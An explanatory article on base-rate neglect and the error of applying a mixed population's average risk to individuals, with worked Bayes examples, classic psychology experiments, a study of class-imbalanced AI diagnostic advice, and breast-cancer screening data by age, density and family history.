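# Base-rate neglect and the error of treating a varied population as one group in risk assessment

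## How a group's rate becomes a judgement about one person

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by the evidence specific to it while giving too little weight to how common the condition or behaviour is. Examples include a doctor treating a positive result as near-proof of a disease that almost nobody has, or an investigator treating an alarm as near-proof of a crime that almost nobody commits. People who do look up the base rate can also make a related mistake, which is to apply the average of a mixed population to every member, although some members carry far more of the risk than others. This mistake has no settled name, but "pooling error" is adequate. Both mistakes occur in medicine, criminal trials, policing, border checks and welfare fraud investigations, and simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish them.

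### One test and a million people

Imagine a population of 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are offenders of some kind, and an authority that tests everybody. The base rate is the share of the population that has the property in question, before any test or other evidence about the individual. Here it is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The test's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, which we can set at 99%. Its false-positive rate is the share of people without the property whom it flags anyway, say 1%. (Medical writers often give the specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.)

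An official dealing with a flagged person needs to know how likely that person is to be an offender. None of these figures gives that probability. It is called the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the property being tested for. The test flags 99 of the 100 offenders and 9,999 (1%) of the other 999,900 people. Of the 10,098 people flagged, 99 are offenders, which is just under 1%.

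Someone who neglects the base rate puts the chance that a flagged person is an offender at 99%, either by mistaking the sensitivity for the predictive value or by subtracting the false-positive rate from 100%. Both methods ignore that innocent people outnumber offenders by almost 10,000 to one, so a small error rate among the innocent produces far more flags than a near-perfect hit rate among offenders.

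Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. In words: take the share of people who have the property and test positive, and divide it by the share of all people who test positive, with the property or without it. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, that is 0.000099 ÷ 0.010098, or about 0.0098.

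People find the formula hard and the counts much easier. *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* cites a meta-analysis in which only 4% of participants drew the correct inference in tasks of this kind. The paper recommends two remedies, translating the percentages into whole numbers of people and using a diagram.

The rule also has an odds version, which *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) applies to criminal trials. The odds of guilt after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence turns up among the guilty as among the innocent. For the test, the ratio is 99% ÷ 1%, or 99. The odds before testing are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying by 99 brings them to about 1 to 101. The test makes guilt nearly a hundred times as probable, but the probability is still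 small because it started so low.

The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on the base rate. Maguire and Looi (2024), in *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, work through a test with the same 99% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A positive result means a 9% chance of disease, which is higher than the figure for the offenders only because the disease is ten times as common.

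### Splitting the population

Now suppose that the million people fall into two groups. Group A has 10,000 members, 90 of them offenders. Group B has 990,000 members and only 10 offenders. The test works equally well in both. Rounded to whole people, the counts are these:

| | Everyone | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Offenders | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Offenders flagged | 99 | 89 | 10 |
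| Others flagged | 9,999 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Share of flagged people who are offenders | about 1% | about 47% | about 0.1% |

A flag is correct almost half the time for members of A, but only once in 1,000 times for members of B. The 1% figure fully accounts for the base rate, yet it is too low for A by a factor of almost fifty and too high for B by a factor of ten.

This is the pooling error, and it differs from base-rate neglect in what goes wrong. In base-rate neglect a frequency is missing from the reasoning, or nearly so. In the pooling error the frequency is there and Bayes' rule may have been applied without a slip, but the frequency belongs to a mixture. A person can even move from one mistake to the other: having learned not to say 99%, the official now says 1% about everybody. (The ecological fallacy, which infers a relation between individuals' traits from a relation between group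 averages, is a different error again.)

RSS (2019), a guide for advocates that the Royal Statistical Society wrote with the barristers' Inns of Court, describes a case in which a partial DNA profile matches one person in 10,000 and both sides agree that 100,000 people could have left the sample. About ten of them would match, so the defence argues that there is only a 10% chance that the defendant left it. The guide calls this the defence fallacy. The defence takes account of the base rate but gives all 100,000 people the same starting probability, when motive, age and alibi almost certainly make some of them much more likely sources than others.

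A pooled rate can still be the right one to use for an individual. If an official has a list of 10,098 flagged names and cannot tell them apart, 1% is the right figure for each name. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) explains that a group's frequency can stand for one member as long as the person judging has no sufficient reason to distinguish between members, even if they know that differences exist. He gives the example of a large class of students about to sit an exam. If you know only the overall failure rate, that rate is your probability that a student named Karl will fail. If you then learn that Karl is particularly bright, the overall rate still holds for the class, but it is no longer your probability for Karl.

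The error is to keep using the pooled figure when information that would divide the pool is available, or to forget that the figure was only a substitute for such information. The reference class is the group whose frequency someone uses for an individual, and evidence about that individual often changes it. A patient who comes to a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever has moved "into a different statistical bucket", as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* puts it, and the prevalence among the general public no longer applies. Deciding how finely to divide is hard because, as Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, each person belongs to indefinitely many groups with different risks.

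### Most offenders are in A, and almost nobody in A is an offender

Group A contains 90 of the 100 offenders, but 9,910 of its 10,000 members, or 99.1%, are innocent. A third easy mistake is to conclude from "90% of offenders are in A" that people in A are probably offenders, or to treat them as though they were. The 90% comes from dividing the 90 offenders in A by all 100 offenders. To find the chance that a member of A is an offender, we divide the same 90 by the group's 10,000 members, which gives 0.9%.

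This is an inverted conditional. Lawyers and statisticians also call it transposing the conditional, and when it involves the chance of finding the evidence on an innocent person, they call it the prosecutor's fallacy. RSS illustrates the fallacy with a poker game, an example it attributes to John Maynard Keynes. The Archbishop of Canterbury deals himself a straight flush, which an honest dealer would do about once in 72,000 hands. Hardly anyone would conclude that the Archbishop has only a one in 72,000 chance of being honest, because cheating archbishops are even rarer. An official who hears "99% of offenders are flagged" and thinks "99% of flagged people are offenders" makes the same swap, which is why base-rate neglect and the inverted conditional so often appear together.

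A Minneapolis drug case shows the error applied to an ethnic group. Two brothers of Hmong descent, Neng and Lee Vue, stood trial after a package containing drugs was sent to their address. According to Di Bello and colleagues, the data available to law enforcement showed that people of Hmong ancestry made up 6% of the city's population but were involved in 95% of its smuggling cases. If, for illustration, one resident in 10,000 was a smuggler, then about one Hmong resident in 630 was, and more than 99.8% were not. The brothers' convictions were reversed, as Judge Morris Sheppard Arnold recounted in a later opinion, because the trial court had improperly admitted testimony suggesting that people of their ethnic background were likely to be involved in opium smuggling.

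*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) offers one explanation of why people make the swap so easily. In its model, people judging a group give too much weight to the types that are more frequent in it than in some comparison group. Offenders are roughly 890 times as common in A as in B, so on this account "offender" comes to mind as typical of A, although fewer than one in a hundred of its members is an offender. The difference between the groups is real, and the paper says that stereotypes of this kind contain a "kernel of truth", but people overestimate the share of offenders in A.

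Group membership is still relevant after the swap is corrected. Belonging to A is about 90 times as common among offenders as among everyone else, which makes it nearly as strong evidence as the test. Neither is enough alone, but together they bring the probability that a person is an offender to 47%.

### What an average leaves out

The relation between the pooled rate and the rates of the subgroups is exact. If a population divides into n groups that do not overlap, then

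overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a group's own rate and each w is that group's share of the total. For the base rate, the shares are shares of people. Group A contributes 1% × 0.9% and group B 99% × 0.00101%, and the two add up to 0.01%. For the positive predictive value the shares have to be shares of flags. Group A supplies only 1.9% of the flags, but at 47% they contribute about 0.88 percentage points of the pooled 0.98%. The other 98.1% of the flags, all in B, contribute only about 0.1 points. The pooled figure therefore lies far from both groups' own rates.

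Anyone who knows the group rates and the weights can calculate the average, but nobody can work out the group rates from the average alone, because many combinations of rates produce it, including one in which everybody's risk is the same. According to Di Bello and colleagues, the average fits a particular subgroup if the rate is roughly uniform across all the subgroups or if that subgroup happens to be typical. Either condition has to be checked against the facts.

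In their hypothetical example, burglaries divide equally among four settings, and the share of burglars with prior convictions varies by setting. It is 40% in wealthy areas by day, 70% in wealthy areas at night, 90% in poorer areas by day and 95% in poorer areas at night, for an average of 74%. If 1% of the population has a prior conviction, having one seems to multiply the odds of guilt by 74. For a daytime burglary in a wealthy area, though, the right figure is 40%, so the multiplier is 40.

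The paper concludes from this that profile evidence is not probative of guilt for a specific crime, because nobody knows the rate for the exact kind of crime at issue. The example supports the weaker conclusion that the average made the evidence look almost twice as strong as it is, since a multiplier of 40 is still very large. The paper's conclusion also requires that the rate in the relevant setting could be anything at all, and whether that is true depends on how much investigators know about such crimes.

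A forecast that gives every case the average can also seem accurate, because it matches the overall rate. Dawid describes a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half of all days. Over a year, the forecasts match the weather perfectly on average, but if it rains every second day, they are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Giving every flagged person in the million a 1% probability of guilt has the same problem. The total is right, and only comparing the 1% with the rate of guilt within A and within B reveals the error.

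The 47% for group A is still an average over whatever kinds of people A contains, even though the population has already been divided once. *Geographic and socioeconomic differences in potentially inappropriate medication among older adults*, a study of prescribing, warns that comparing group averages may stigmatise people in groups with bad averages and raise false expectations among people in groups with good ones.

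### Error rates vary too

So far the test has made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, as textbooks usually assume. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to regard sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but adds in a parenthesis that features of the population may cause them to vary in practice.

The result can change a great deal if the test's false-positive rate differs between the groups. If the test wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people in A and about 0.9% of those in B, the overall false-positive rate is still 1% and the total number of false flags is still 9,999, so an evaluation that reported only the overall rate would not show the change. But A now has 991 false flags instead of 99, and the chance that a flagged member of A is an offender drops from 47% to about 8%. An innocent member of A is also eleven times as likely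 to be flagged as an innocent member of B.

Maguire and Looi give medical figures in which both the base rate and the false-positive rate vary. Anti-NMDAR encephalitis is a rare autoimmune brain disease that can look like schizophrenia, and a blood test detects the antibodies involved. If the test has a sensitivity of 86% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a member of the general public who tests positive has a 0.0051% probability of having the disease, because only about six people in a million have it. For a patient with a first episode of psychosis, the probability is 8%, because about 1% of these patients have the disease. But the 10% comes from a study of healthy people and patients with various neuropsychiatric disorders. Another study found the antibodies in patients who proved to have other conditions, and its false-positive rate was 23.2%. Using that rate for the psychosis patients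 lowers the probability from 8% to under 4%, so the estimate depends heavily on choosing a false-positive rate that fits the people being tested. The two studies may have differed in other ways too, so the gap between their rates cannot be attributed to their patients alone.

Error rates can also differ between individuals, which makes retesting a less reliable remedy for false alarms. In Maguire and Looi's example of the one-in-1,000 disease, a second positive result raises the probability from 9% to 91%. This is correct only if every healthy person has the same 1% chance of a false positive at each test, regardless of earlier results. The 1% rate could instead arise because one healthy person in 100 has a lasting trait that triggers a positive result every time, in which case the second result adds no information.

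### When a small probability is enough to act on

Whether a test with a predictive value of 1% is worth using depends on what happens to the people it flags. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American notes, but people put up with the inconvenience because the alarm saves lives when there is a fire.

Medicine has a formal rule for this, which Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on balance when

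p × B > (1 − p) × H

or, rearranged, when p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + B/H). If the benefit is equal to the harm, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, it is 1%. The rule carries over to any choice between acting and holding back, provided that someone can put the benefit and the harm on a common scale, which in criminal justice is a good deal harder than in a clinic.

In 2016 the Australian and New Zealand guidelines recommended giving the blood test to everyone with a first episode of psychosis. Maguire and Looi argue that, because the yield is low, doctors should test only patients with suggestive symptoms. By the threshold rule, acting on the 8% probability for the psychosis patients makes sense if the benefit to a true case is more than about twelve times the harm to a false one. The benefit is early treatment of a serious disease. The harm might be an unnecessary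 lumbar puncture or unnecessary immunotherapy, and the threshold is different for each. Maguire and Looi's case for selecting patients is plausible, but the 8% does not settle it because they describe the benefits and harms without putting numbers on them.

Pooling can lead to a wrong decision as well as a wrong estimate. Suppose that stopping an offender in the million does 200 times as much good as troubling an innocent person does harm. Acting on a flag is then worthwhile if the chance that the flagged person is an offender exceeds about 0.5%. The pooled figure of 1% is above this threshold, so the authority acts on every flag, for a net gain of 9,801 units, where one unit is the harm of troubling one innocent person. But the chance for a flag in B is only 0.1%, well below the threshold. Acting on those flags loses 7,900 units, and the authority would have gained 17,701 by acting on flags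 in A alone. If stopping an offender does only 50 times as much good as troubling an innocent person does harm, the threshold rises to about 2%. The pooled figure is now too low, so the authority abandons a test that would still have been worth using in A.

These sums count every false alarm equally, whoever suffers it. Under the policy that scores best, every innocent person the authority troubles belongs to group A. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness, which the threshold rule was not designed to address.

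## Taxis, engineers and doctors: what the experiments found

Psychologists have studied base-rate neglect in experiments since the early 1970s. They usually give people a base rate and some evidence about one case, ask for a probability, and compare the answer with the one from Bayes' rule. Most people do badly, and psychologists disagree about why. Some think the problems used in the experiments make people seem worse at this kind of reasoning than they are.

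### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 171 people that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each. About half heard that the group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the rest heard that it was 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the 100, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

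The difference in base rates should have changed people's answers a great deal. The odds that a randomly chosen man is an engineer are 70 to 30 in one version and 30 to 70 in the other, a difference of a factor of 5.44. A description is equally strong evidence in both versions, so the odds people give after reading it should differ by the same factor. If people in the 30-engineer version put a man's chances of being an engineer at 50%, those in the 70-engineer version should say about 84%. The actual average answers were 50% and 55%.

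The participants knew how to use a base rate when they had no other information. When asked about a man chosen at random, with no description, they answered 30% in one version and 70% in the other. But they stopped using the base rate when given a description, even a worthless one. Kahneman and Tversky described Dick as an able and motivated man of 30 whose colleagues liked him, which was meant to give no hint of his profession. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both versions.

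Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, or "representativeness". Jack seems like an engineer however many engineers are in the group. In another of their experiments, 65 people read about Tom W., an intelligent, orderly and rather dull student, and ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. A separate group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. More than 95% of the graduate students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although other participants estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.

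The graduate students did not even trust the description. They had learned that it came from projective tests, a type of personality test, and their median estimate was that predictions from such tests were right only 23% of the time. Someone who doubts the evidence should rely more on the base rate.

### The taxi problem

Kahneman and Tversky also devised a problem that doesn't involve judging personality. A city has two taxi companies, Blue, with 85% of the cabs, and Green, with 15%. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

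If the witness saw 100 of the city's cabs, 15 would be Green and the witness would call 12 of them Green. The other 85 would be Blue, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Green. Only 12 of the 29 cabs called Green would be Green, so the probability that the cab was Green is 41%, and it is more likely to have been Blue despite the testimony.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) reports that the median and most common answers were both 80% in three studies with 147 participants in total. When Bar-Hillel gave the problem to applicants to the Hebrew University, 36% answered exactly 80% and only about 10% came close to 41%. The typical answer still matched the witness's accuracy when the order of the information, the colours or the percentages changed.

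### Doctors and test results

Doctors make the same mistake with medical tests. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease, given no information about symptoms. Among 1,000 people there would be one true case and about 50 false alarms, so the answer is about 2%. The most common reply was 95%, from 27 of the 60, and only 11 gave the right answer. The question left out the test's sensitivity, so the 2% answer assumes that the test catches every case.

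The physician David Eddy (1982) used a question about mammograms that included the test's sensitivity. In it, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of the women without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites Eddy's report that 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%.

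### Why people leave the base rate out

Resemblance cannot explain the taxi results, since a witness's statement does not resemble a Green cab or a Blue one. Bar-Hillel proposed that people ignore base rates because they consider them irrelevant. On her account, people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem, judge by the most relevant one, and combine two pieces only if they seem equally relevant. In an earlier study by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic, participants chose between written arguments that only the cab numbers mattered, that only the witness mattered, and, correctly, that both did. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered.

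People can combine two uncertain pieces of evidence when both seem to bear on the case. Bar-Hillel gave 27 people a version of the cab problem with two witnesses, one who was 80% accurate and said the cab was Green and another who was 70% accurate and said it was Blue. All but one of the answers put the probability that the cab was Green between 50% and 60%, and 14 people said 55%, the average of the 80% and 30% that the witnesses' statements would suggest separately. Averaging is the wrong method, and the right answer is about 23% if the witnesses' errors are independent. The participants took account of both witnesses but still ignored the proportion of Green cabs.

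If relevance is the explanation, people should use a base rate more when it seems to concern the case directly. Bar-Hillel tested this with a story about a pumping station with two motors, one responsible for 85% of past breakdowns and the other for 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time indicates that the more reliable motor failed. The numbers are the same as in the taxi problem, but here the base rate suggests that one motor is in worse condition. The median answer from 39 people was 40%, almost exactly right. In a version of the taxi problem, she also made the evidence about the individual cab seem less specific. An injured pedestrian did not see the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The median answer was 48%.

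These results only partly support her account. In five stories of the motor type, all with the same numbers, the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. Across the motor and intercom problems, the most common answer was still 80%. Bar-Hillel acknowledged that she had no systematic theory of what makes information seem relevant, so it is hard to predict which stories will lead people to use the base rate.

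One of her suggestions was that people use base rates they can interpret as causes. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007) developed a more detailed causal account, in which people reason from a mental model of what causes what. A bare statement that some healthy women test positive is difficult to fit into such a model because it gives no cause for the false positives. According to McNair, they showed that supplying a cause can overcome base-rate neglect in the mammogram problem. For example, instead of reading that 15% of women without cancer test positive, people might read that 30% of these women have a benign cyst and that half of those with a cyst test positive, which gives the same 15% rate but explains where it comes from.

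### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that earlier experimenters had tested people with the wrong kind of numbers. Percentages are a recent invention, they reasoned, whereas people and animals have always learned by keeping track of how often things happen. The mammogram problem can be stated in counts: ten of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and eight of these ten test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. How many of the women who test positive have cancer? The answer is 8 out of 103, and anyone who sees that the 8 and the 95 must be added can work it out.

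In their first experiment, 60 students at the University of Salzburg each solved 15 problems in two versions. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. The students got 16% of answers correct with the standard percentages and 46% with counts. They had no training or hints, so the improvement came from the wording.

The improvement depends on the counts coming from one population. In a second experiment with 15 students, statements such as "1% of women have breast cancer" produced no more correct answers than statements about one woman's probability, although percentages are also frequencies in some sense. Counts from a single population already contain the base rate. A doctor who has seen eight sick patients and 95 healthy patients with a symptom does not need to know how rare the disease is, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage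 conclude that ignoring the base rate is then perfectly rational. This works only if the next patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones, so the old counts would mislead a doctor who moved to a clinic where the disease is more common.

The students' written working also showed that neglecting the base rate was only one of several mistakes. The most common wrong method across all versions was to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity and stop there. In the mammogram problem that gives 0.8%, which is far too low. This method uses the base rate but leaves out the false positives.

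Later research confirmed that counts help, but less than the first experiment suggested. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers ("natural frequencies" is the usual name for such counts). The advantage was smaller when both the count and percentage versions came with a diagram. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, by Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), reports that in McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis of the following year, 2017, counts raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 24%. Weber and colleagues found that many of those who still fail convert the counts back into percentages and then go wrong in the harder calculation. They suspect that school is partly responsible, because German pupils spend years learning to solve such problems with probabilities.

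Barbey and Sloman argued in 2007 that people neglect base rates because their quick, associative judgement fails to represent how the groups in a problem fit inside one another. On this view, counts help because they make it easy to see that the 103 women who test positive include the eight with cancer. The theory that the human mind evolved to handle counts also predicts that people will do better with counts than with percentages, so the improvement, whatever its size, does not show which explanation is right.

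### Is it always a mistake?

Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, complained that psychologists had been "oversold" on base-rate neglect. His review concluded that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that the amount depends on the structure of the task and how people picture it. In the engineers and lawyers experiment, the averages of 50% and 55% are close, but the difference is statistically significant. Participants therefore gave the base rate some weight, though far less than Bayes' rule requires, so both sides can cite the result.

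Koehler's more serious objection is that the experimenters' answer may be wrong. Few real decisions fit the textbook pattern, in which one base rate is clearly the right one. The 41% in the taxi problem assumes that the share of Green cabs in the city equals the chance that a cab in a night-time accident is Green. But the relevant reference class is cabs that have accidents at night in that part of the city, and the problem gives no figures for those. If Green cabs have twice as many such accidents per cab as Blue ones, the answer rises from 41% to 59%. If they have nearly six times as many, the supposedly fallacious answer of 80% is correct. Bar-Hillel herself accepted that a base rate for the part of town where the accident happened could legitimately replace the citywide one.

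This is a good objection to the taxi problem, but it does not justify most of the 80% answers. The people who gave them had no reason to think that Green cabs were so much more dangerous, and when experiments changed the percentages, people still gave the witness's accuracy whatever the base rate was. The objection is even weaker for the engineers and lawyers, because the instructions stated that the descriptions were chosen at random from the group of 100. Some participants may have doubted this, and in Dick's case they would have been right, since Kahneman and Tversky had made him up. Such doubt would justify distrusting the base rate, but hardly answering 50%.

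*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), a response to Koehler, called his critique persuasive but warned that he may have overstated the case. It defended both laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard. That seems fair. The experiments show that people underweight base rates given in a written problem, but they reveal less about how much people underweight base rates in their own work.

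Koehler found that people give base rates more weight when they learn them implicitly, by meeting cases one after another, than when they read them as a statistic. *The effect of base rate, careful analysis, and the distinction between decisions* (2007), a commentary on Barbey and Sloman's article, notes that associative thinking sometimes leads people to overweight base rates. It suggests that people typically neglect base rates when they decide from written descriptions and overweight them when they decide from experience. An experienced customs officer may therefore make different mistakes from a student answering a questionnaire.

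### From one person to a whole group

Psychologists have studied the pooling error much less directly. The closest research concerns how much variety people see within a group. In 1980 George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed Princeton and Rutgers students a person making a choice, and told them which of the two universities that person attended. The participants then estimated how many others at that university would make the same choice. They generalised more readily when the person attended the other university than when the person attended their own. The tendency to see other groups as more uniform than one's own is called the outgroup homogeneity effect.

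Later tests found that the effect is real but small on average. It is strongest for lasting groups outside the laboratory and weakest for groups that experimenters create. Members of small minorities may see their own group as the more uniform one. Guinote and colleagues (2002) call the effect "consistent, although not universal". Their experiments suggest that some of the perceived difference can be accurate. When they had groups with more and less power interact, members of the more powerful groups differed more from one another.

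Part of the effect may also arise without any prejudice, because people usually know fewer members of other groups than of their own. Suppose one person in ten in every group has an unusual opinion. Someone who has met three members of a group has a 73% chance of never having encountered that opinion there, while for someone who has met 50, the chance is about 0.5%. The first person will naturally think the group is more uniform.

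No study appears to have linked this tendency to base-rate neglect, for instance by measuring both in the same people. The two could easily be unrelated. In the engineers experiment, people gave too little weight to information about the group when judging an individual, whereas Quattrone and Jones's participants generalized heavily from one individual to the group. Someone who sees a group as uniform will plausibly also assign all its members the same risk, but the experiments on perceived variety did not test that.

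### When an AI over-predicts a rare disease

People increasingly get evidence about a case from AI systems, which may themselves have learned from data with distorted base rates. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied class imbalance, in which training data contain far more examples of one category than of others. They trained two versions of a tool that distinguishes the common cold, influenza and dengue fever. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue.

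The 46 participants, all living in the UK, read that colds are extremely common, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. They then diagnosed 120 fictitious patients, 60 with each version of the AI. For each patient, they saw nonspecific symptoms, chose a disease, received the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The researchers selected cases so that each version was right exactly half the time, so any difference in how people responded would reflect the kind of mistakes the AI made, not the number.

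Participants were much less willing to accept good advice from the version trained mostly on dengue. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced version. They were also better at resisting bad advice, keeping a correct first answer 75% of the time instead of 58%. Von Felten and colleagues think some participants noticed the bias and stopped listening. But this version often suggested dengue, so a person who remembered that dengue is very rare would also have had good reason to reject its advice, even when it was correct.

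The advice still influenced participants. With the unbalanced version, seeing the advice roughly doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold. Participants also became more likely to choose dengue as the trials went on, even in their first answers, before they had seen any advice for that patient. With the balanced version, participants chose dengue and influenza less often over time. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that a biased AI can strengthen people's neglect of base rates and that an unbiased one can reduce it.

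The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence on accepting advice. At the start, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not entirely ignored its rarity, but they chose it far more often than six locally acquired cases in Europe would justify. A third of the balanced version's training cases were dengue, so it did not reflect the true base rates either. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plans. They also accept that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure or suggestion one has just seen, could explain some of the pattern.

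## Breast-cancer screening: one test, many populations

In the mammogram question that so many doctors got wrong, every woman has the same 1% chance of having cancer and the same chance of a false alarm. In real screening programmes both figures vary between groups of women, and so does the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Radiologists who see something suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, recall the woman for more tests. These may include a biopsy, the removal of a small piece of tissue for examination.

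### What a recall means for different women

Payne, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Breast density effect on the sensitivity of digital screening mammography*, analysed the mammograms of 49,948 women aged 50 to 70 at one British centre, where women attend every three years. In about 18% of recalls, the woman had cancer. The figure was 13.7% for women aged 60 and under and 26.4% for older women.

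Most of this difference comes from mammography's greater accuracy in older women, not from their higher base rate. Over three years, 14.2 of every 1,000 older women had cancer, compared with 11.0 of every 1,000 younger ones. Putting the higher base rate into Bayes' rule with the younger women's error rates gives a predictive value of only 17%. But mammograms also detected 73% of the older women's cancers and 61% of the younger women's, and radiologists wrongly recalled 2.9% of healthy older women and 4.3% of healthy younger ones. One reason for the difference in recall rates is that younger women are more often having their first mammogram, so there are no earlier images for comparison. Leaving out first mammograms halves the difference.

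Breast density also matters. Dense breasts contain more glandular and fibrous tissue and less fat, and this tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray. Payne and colleagues used software to sort the women into four density categories, and the two extremes looked like this:

| | Fattiest breasts | Densest breasts |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 8,658 | 4,833 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 16.1 |
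| Sensitivity | 75% | 51% |
| False-positive rate | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| Share of recalls that were correct | 19% | 16% |
| Missed cancers per 1,000 women | 1.8 | 7.9 |

Cancer was more than twice as common in women with the densest breasts, but a recall was slightly less likely to be correct, though that difference could be due to chance. A normal result was much less reassuring for these women, because screening missed over four times as many cancers per 1,000.

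*Tomosynthesis vs Digital Mammography Screening in Women with a Family History* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports on 208,945 women in the United States whose relatives had had breast cancer. With conventional digital mammography, 7.4% of recalls were correct for women with at least two affected first-degree relatives (mothers, sisters or daughters), 6.5% for women with one, and 4.0% for women whose only affected relatives were more distant, such as aunts. The base rate explains most of this pattern, because the cancer rate fell from 8.2 to 4.8 per 1,000 examinations across the groups while sensitivity and specificity changed little. The groups may also have differed in age, since the researchers adjusted their figures to compare two types of mammography, not the groups.

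"Family history" is therefore a mixed category. With newer, three-dimensional mammography, 6.9% of recalls were correct across all the women in the study, and national figures from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) imply about 7% for American women in general. So a woman who knows only that she has some family history has learned very little about what a recall means for her.

The British and American figures also differ a great deal from each other. American radiologists recalled about 10% of the women in Li and colleagues' study, and the British centre recalled 4.6%. Most of the American women had a mammogram every year, so there were fewer new cancers to find each time. The sensitivities are hard to compare because the two studies counted missed cancers differently. Payne and colleagues calculated the British figure of 67% by counting every cancer diagnosed within 40 months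 of a normal mammogram as a miss, including some that may not have existed when the woman attended. If they had counted only those diagnosed within a year, as the American researchers did, the figure would have been 93%.

### Why a new base rate is not enough

Keeping a test's published error rates and changing only the base rate for a new group would have overstated the risk of cancer in recalled women with the densest breasts. Their base rate, combined with the error rates for the fattiest breasts, gives a predictive value of 34%, about twice the real figure of 16%. A recall multiplied the odds of cancer by about 31 for women with the fattiest breasts but by only about 12 for women with the densest, and this weaker evidence cancelled out their higher base rate.

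This is an example of the spectrum effect, in which a test's sensitivity and specificity change with the mix of people who take it. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to the problem in 1978. A researcher who tries a new test on very ill patients and healthy volunteers may find that it separates them almost perfectly. The same test can do much worse in a clinic, where many patients have early disease and many of the others have a condition that resembles it.

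According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, sensitivity differs between populations because many tests use a cut-off to turn a continuous measurement into a yes or a no, and because diseases are more severe in some populations than in others. Specificity varies too, because people without the disease may have other conditions that affect the test.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI as a test for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which the measure of accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms. Someone who used those studies to interpret a scan of a woman without symptoms would trust the result far too much.

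Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, offer the rule of thumb that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. In fatty breasts, cancer is rarer and specificity is higher, as expected, but sensitivity is also higher, contrary to the rule, because there is less dense tissue to hide a tumour. No general correction will therefore work, and error rates have to be estimated from people like those taking the test. These estimates may be unreliable for small groups.

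A test's error rates can change without altering what a result means. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) examined cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. Age affected the test's sensitivity or specificity but not its likelihood ratios, which determine how far a result should move the odds. The presence of human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, affected the likelihood ratios as well.

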